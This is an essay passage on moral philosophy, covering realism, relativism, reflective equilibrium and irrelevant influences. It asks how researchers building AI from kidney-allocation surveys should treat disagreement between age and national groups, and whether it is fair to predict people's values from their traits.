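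Other evidence can narrow the possibilities. If older respondents overestimate how long a 70-year-old would live with a new kidney, a researcher could give everyone the same survival figures and ask again. A smaller gap between older and younger respondents would suggest that part of their disagreement was about medical facts. Respondents could also explain their answers, as Keswani and colleagues recommend for people whose own answers change over time. But if both groups know the facts and still disagree, deciding whether one of them is biased requires a view about morality.

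### Moral views that vary with age or country

*Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) defines moral realism as the view that moral judgments are attempts to report facts and that some of these reports are true. For a realist, the two age groups can have incompatible beliefs about the same patient, in which case at most one group is right.

Disagreement alone does not refute moral realism. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, points out that although the ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we reject it, there may still be a truth about slavery that the Greeks got wrong. A better argument against realism, usually credited to the philosopher John Mackie, is that differences in ways of life explain the variation in moral codes better than faulty perception of moral facts does. On this account, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies,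 not the other way round.

Enoch, who is a realist, replies that moral disagreement has many other explanations. Moral questions are complicated, people reason badly or fail to imagine someone else's position, and self-interest distorts their views. He considers self-interest an especially powerful explanation because it also accounts for why people disagree more about morality than about mathematics, where they usually have less at stake. If self-interest distorts people's moral views, those views should tend to suit them, and Enoch thinks they do.

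This explanation fits the kidney example well, since each group supports patients of its own age more than the other group does. But it does not show which group is biased. Younger respondents may be overestimating the importance of youth, or older ones may just as easily be underestimating it. Enoch also doubts that better factual knowledge would end all moral disagreement, and he admits that his explanations are only sketches.

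Relativists think that whether a moral claim is true depends on a person's or group's standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes several versions. In the simplest, someone who calls an action right is only reporting their own approval. The older and younger respondents could then both be right, but they would not be disagreeing, which many philosophers find implausible. Other relativists say moral truth depends on shared standards. If Brazilians and Swedes have different standards, both countries' answers about the kidney may be correct. But if older and younger people in one country share the same standards, at least one age group may be misapplying them.

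Another version makes the truth of a claim depend on who is assessing it. The two groups then disagree about a single claim, and at most one of them is right from any one point of view. A hospital committee could call the older respondents mistaken by its own standards and still accept that another committee, with different standards, could correctly say the opposite.

Non-cognitivists go further and deny that moral convictions are beliefs. They regard these convictions as attitudes, such as desires, and see moral disagreement as a clash between desires that cannot both be satisfied. On this view there is no right weight for the survey to estimate, and the hospital has to find an acceptable compromise.

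Some differences between countries may reflect different circumstances rather than different values. The encyclopedia gives the example of polygamy, which could be acceptable in one society and not in another even if everyone accepts the same basic principles. Respondents in a country where transplant patients rarely survive long might similarly put less weight on a patient's youth, because a young patient would gain fewer extra years there.

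### What people would think after reflection

Another approach is to ask what people would think if they knew the facts and had reflected carefully, rather than rely on their first answers. A common method is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Someone who believes that every patient has an equal claim to treatment, but always chooses the younger patient, would have to revise either the principle or the choices.

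Freedman and colleagues similarly note that people often have racial and gender biases that they themselves reject and would not want an AI to copy. Their survey method partly addresses this by asking people which attributes should and should not count, then considering only those with more supporters than opponents. Age passed easily, with only 10 mentions against it. Most people found it unacceptable to consider race, so the researchers left it out of the patient descriptions, although they warn that subtler biases could remain.

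Philosophers disagree about how much difference reflection would make. A well-known test case, discussed in the encyclopedia, comes from research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. They found that a "culture of honor" in the American South permits harsh responses to minor insults, and traced it to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for violence helped protect cattle. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that this disagreement between Southerners and Northerners might persist even under ideal conditions, because neither side seems ignorant of the facts. Simon Fitzpatrick replies that such disagreements threaten realism much less if people ought to form moral views through reflective equilibrium, which the Americans in these studies presumably had not done. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* objects that reflective equilibrium would probably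 not make people converge.

The survey took about seven minutes, so the kidney respondents had not reached reflective equilibrium. A researcher could give them more information, show them the principles that their choices imply, and let them revise their answers. But the method is vague, so it is hard to tell whether someone has applied it properly. Philosophers disagree on whether emotion distorts moral judgment or improves it. A researcher who discarded "unreflective" answers would have a lot of freedom to keep the ones they thought were right.

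### Does an irrelevant trait give reason for doubt?

Suppose a respondent over 60 chooses to give the kidney to the old light drinker, then learns that at 30 she would probably have chosen the young heavy drinker. Her age seems irrelevant to which patient should get the kidney, so she may wonder whether to trust her answer.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses a similar case. The philosopher G. A. Cohen realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen had chosen Oxford, and it disturbed him that this choice might explain his view. Vavova calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it does not bear on whether the belief is true.

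The encyclopedia describes one way to make the worry precise: knowledge requires a "safe" belief, one that could not easily have been wrong given how the person formed it. If people who reason in the same way reach opposite answers depending on their age, even a respondent who is right could easily have been wrong. But it is hard to say what counts as reasoning in the same way, and how easily a belief could have been wrong before it counts as unsafe.

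Ronald Dworkin replies to the worry by arguing that a person with good reasons for a belief can treat a helpful upbringing as luck. Vavova finds this too dismissive. If you learn that someone hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt the belief, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about Maine.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational conclusion. For example, palaeontologists who have read the same research may reasonably disagree about what killed the dinosaurs because they have different but acceptable standards for judging evidence. Schoenfield thinks that in such cases, learning that your upbringing led you to one permitted conclusion need not make you much less confident in it. Vavova answers that an irrelevant influence may still show that you have violated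 your own standards. A respondent who claims to ignore patients' ages but consistently favours patients of her own age should be worried, whether or not other standards are reasonable.

Others think the worry is really about disagreement. *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement* (Mogensen, 2016) defends the view that if an arbitrary origin undermines a belief, it does so because of the significance of other people's disagreement. *The moral evil demons* (Wedgwood, 2010) argues that people do not always have to suspend judgment when others disagree, because they can rationally treat their own intuitions differently from other people's beliefs.

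Wedgwood's reply may reassure an individual respondent, but it is little use to a hospital, which has no intuitions of its own and only has other people's answers. Schoenfield's reply is also of limited use, because two groups can both be rational without both being right, and the hospital still has to choose a patient.

Vavova concludes that an irrelevant influence undermines a belief only if it is evidence of error. This seems the most useful standard for a survey. If respondents of different ages give different weight to youth, that is a reason to check for self-interest or false beliefs, but it does not by itself justify discarding anyone's answer. Age may even be relevant, since an older respondent who has been seriously ill may understand something about dialysis that a healthy 30-year-old does not.

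### Is it fair to predict values from traits?

A developer might also use the interaction to guess what someone values without asking them. One objection is that this is stereotyping. In the example, 55 percent of older respondents' answers favour the old light drinker, so a system that assumed this choice for every older person would be wrong 45 percent of the time. Demographic traits are usually weak predictors, so many real cases would be no better.

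Greater accuracy would not remove every objection. A 70-year-old might reasonably want others to treat her views as her own and not as typical of her age. The encyclopedia's article on jury theorems considers a related proposal to deny the vote to citizens without a university education because they might judge less well. Education may be a misleading sign of competence, and some people think exclusion would be unfair even if education were a reliable sign. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded could rightly object to being ruled by others. A hospital that gave older respondents' answers less weight because it considered them biased would face the same objection.

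Models can also invade privacy by inferring opinions that people chose not to disclose. Someone may be willing to state their age and postcode but not what they think about alcoholics. Many countries legally protect traits such as race, sex and religion because of a history of discrimination. Using a respondent's race to predict their values could have a similar effect to using a patient's race to allocate a kidney, although the two are not the same. If white respondents favoured white patients, for example, a model that accurately reproduced each group's preferences would also reproduce this bias.

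Leaving traits out also has drawbacks. A pooled model applies the same weights to older people as to everybody else, which in effect attributes the majority's values to the minority. Researchers also need to record traits to find out whether a model serves some groups badly, or whether respondents favour patients like themselves.

When people are available, a developer can avoid much of the problem by asking them directly. People tend to prefer being asked, and their answers can correct a false assumption about their group. Asking does not help with people who cannot answer, or with the millions who were never surveyed. But correcting an unrepresentative sample requires only group averages, not predictions about any particular person, so it is much easier to defend than using someone's age to decide what they would want.

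### What each position would permit in the kidney exchange

A realist could use the survey as evidence, but would not give the majority any special authority. If doctors could show that respondents had misunderstood the prognosis for skin cancer, the exchange should correct the weight on cancer, no matter how many people had agreed on it. Respondents' traits would help detect bias. A realist could also give a mistaken minority some influence out of fairness. Enoch distinguishes reasons to be tolerant, which concern how to treat people, from reasons to think there is no moral truth.

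A relativist who ties moral truth to shared standards could let each country set its own priorities, and would see no reason to average Brazilian answers with Swedish ones. Within a country, such a relativist could still use Condorcet's theorem. According to the encyclopedia, the theorem does not require moral facts to be independent of society, as long as they exist before the vote. If respondents are trying to apply a shared standard, the majority may be more likely to apply it correctly.

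Someone who cares about idealised preferences would treat the first round of answers as provisional. The exchange could inform respondents, let them reconsider, and leave out any attribute they rejected on reflection, even if it had affected their choices. Traits could show which groups needed more information, but could not replace reflection. A non-cognitivist would need one of the rules for combining preferences, and could use traits to ensure that each group had its share of influence.

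Objections to predicting people's values from their traits would rule out only some uses of traits. Even a strict opponent of stereotyping could accept a correction for having too few older respondents. The same person would probably object if Freedman's lottery gave each donor weights typical of their age and religion and the result were described as the donor's wishes. If the exchange wanted to follow donors' wishes, it could ask them to choose between a few pairs of patients when they registered.
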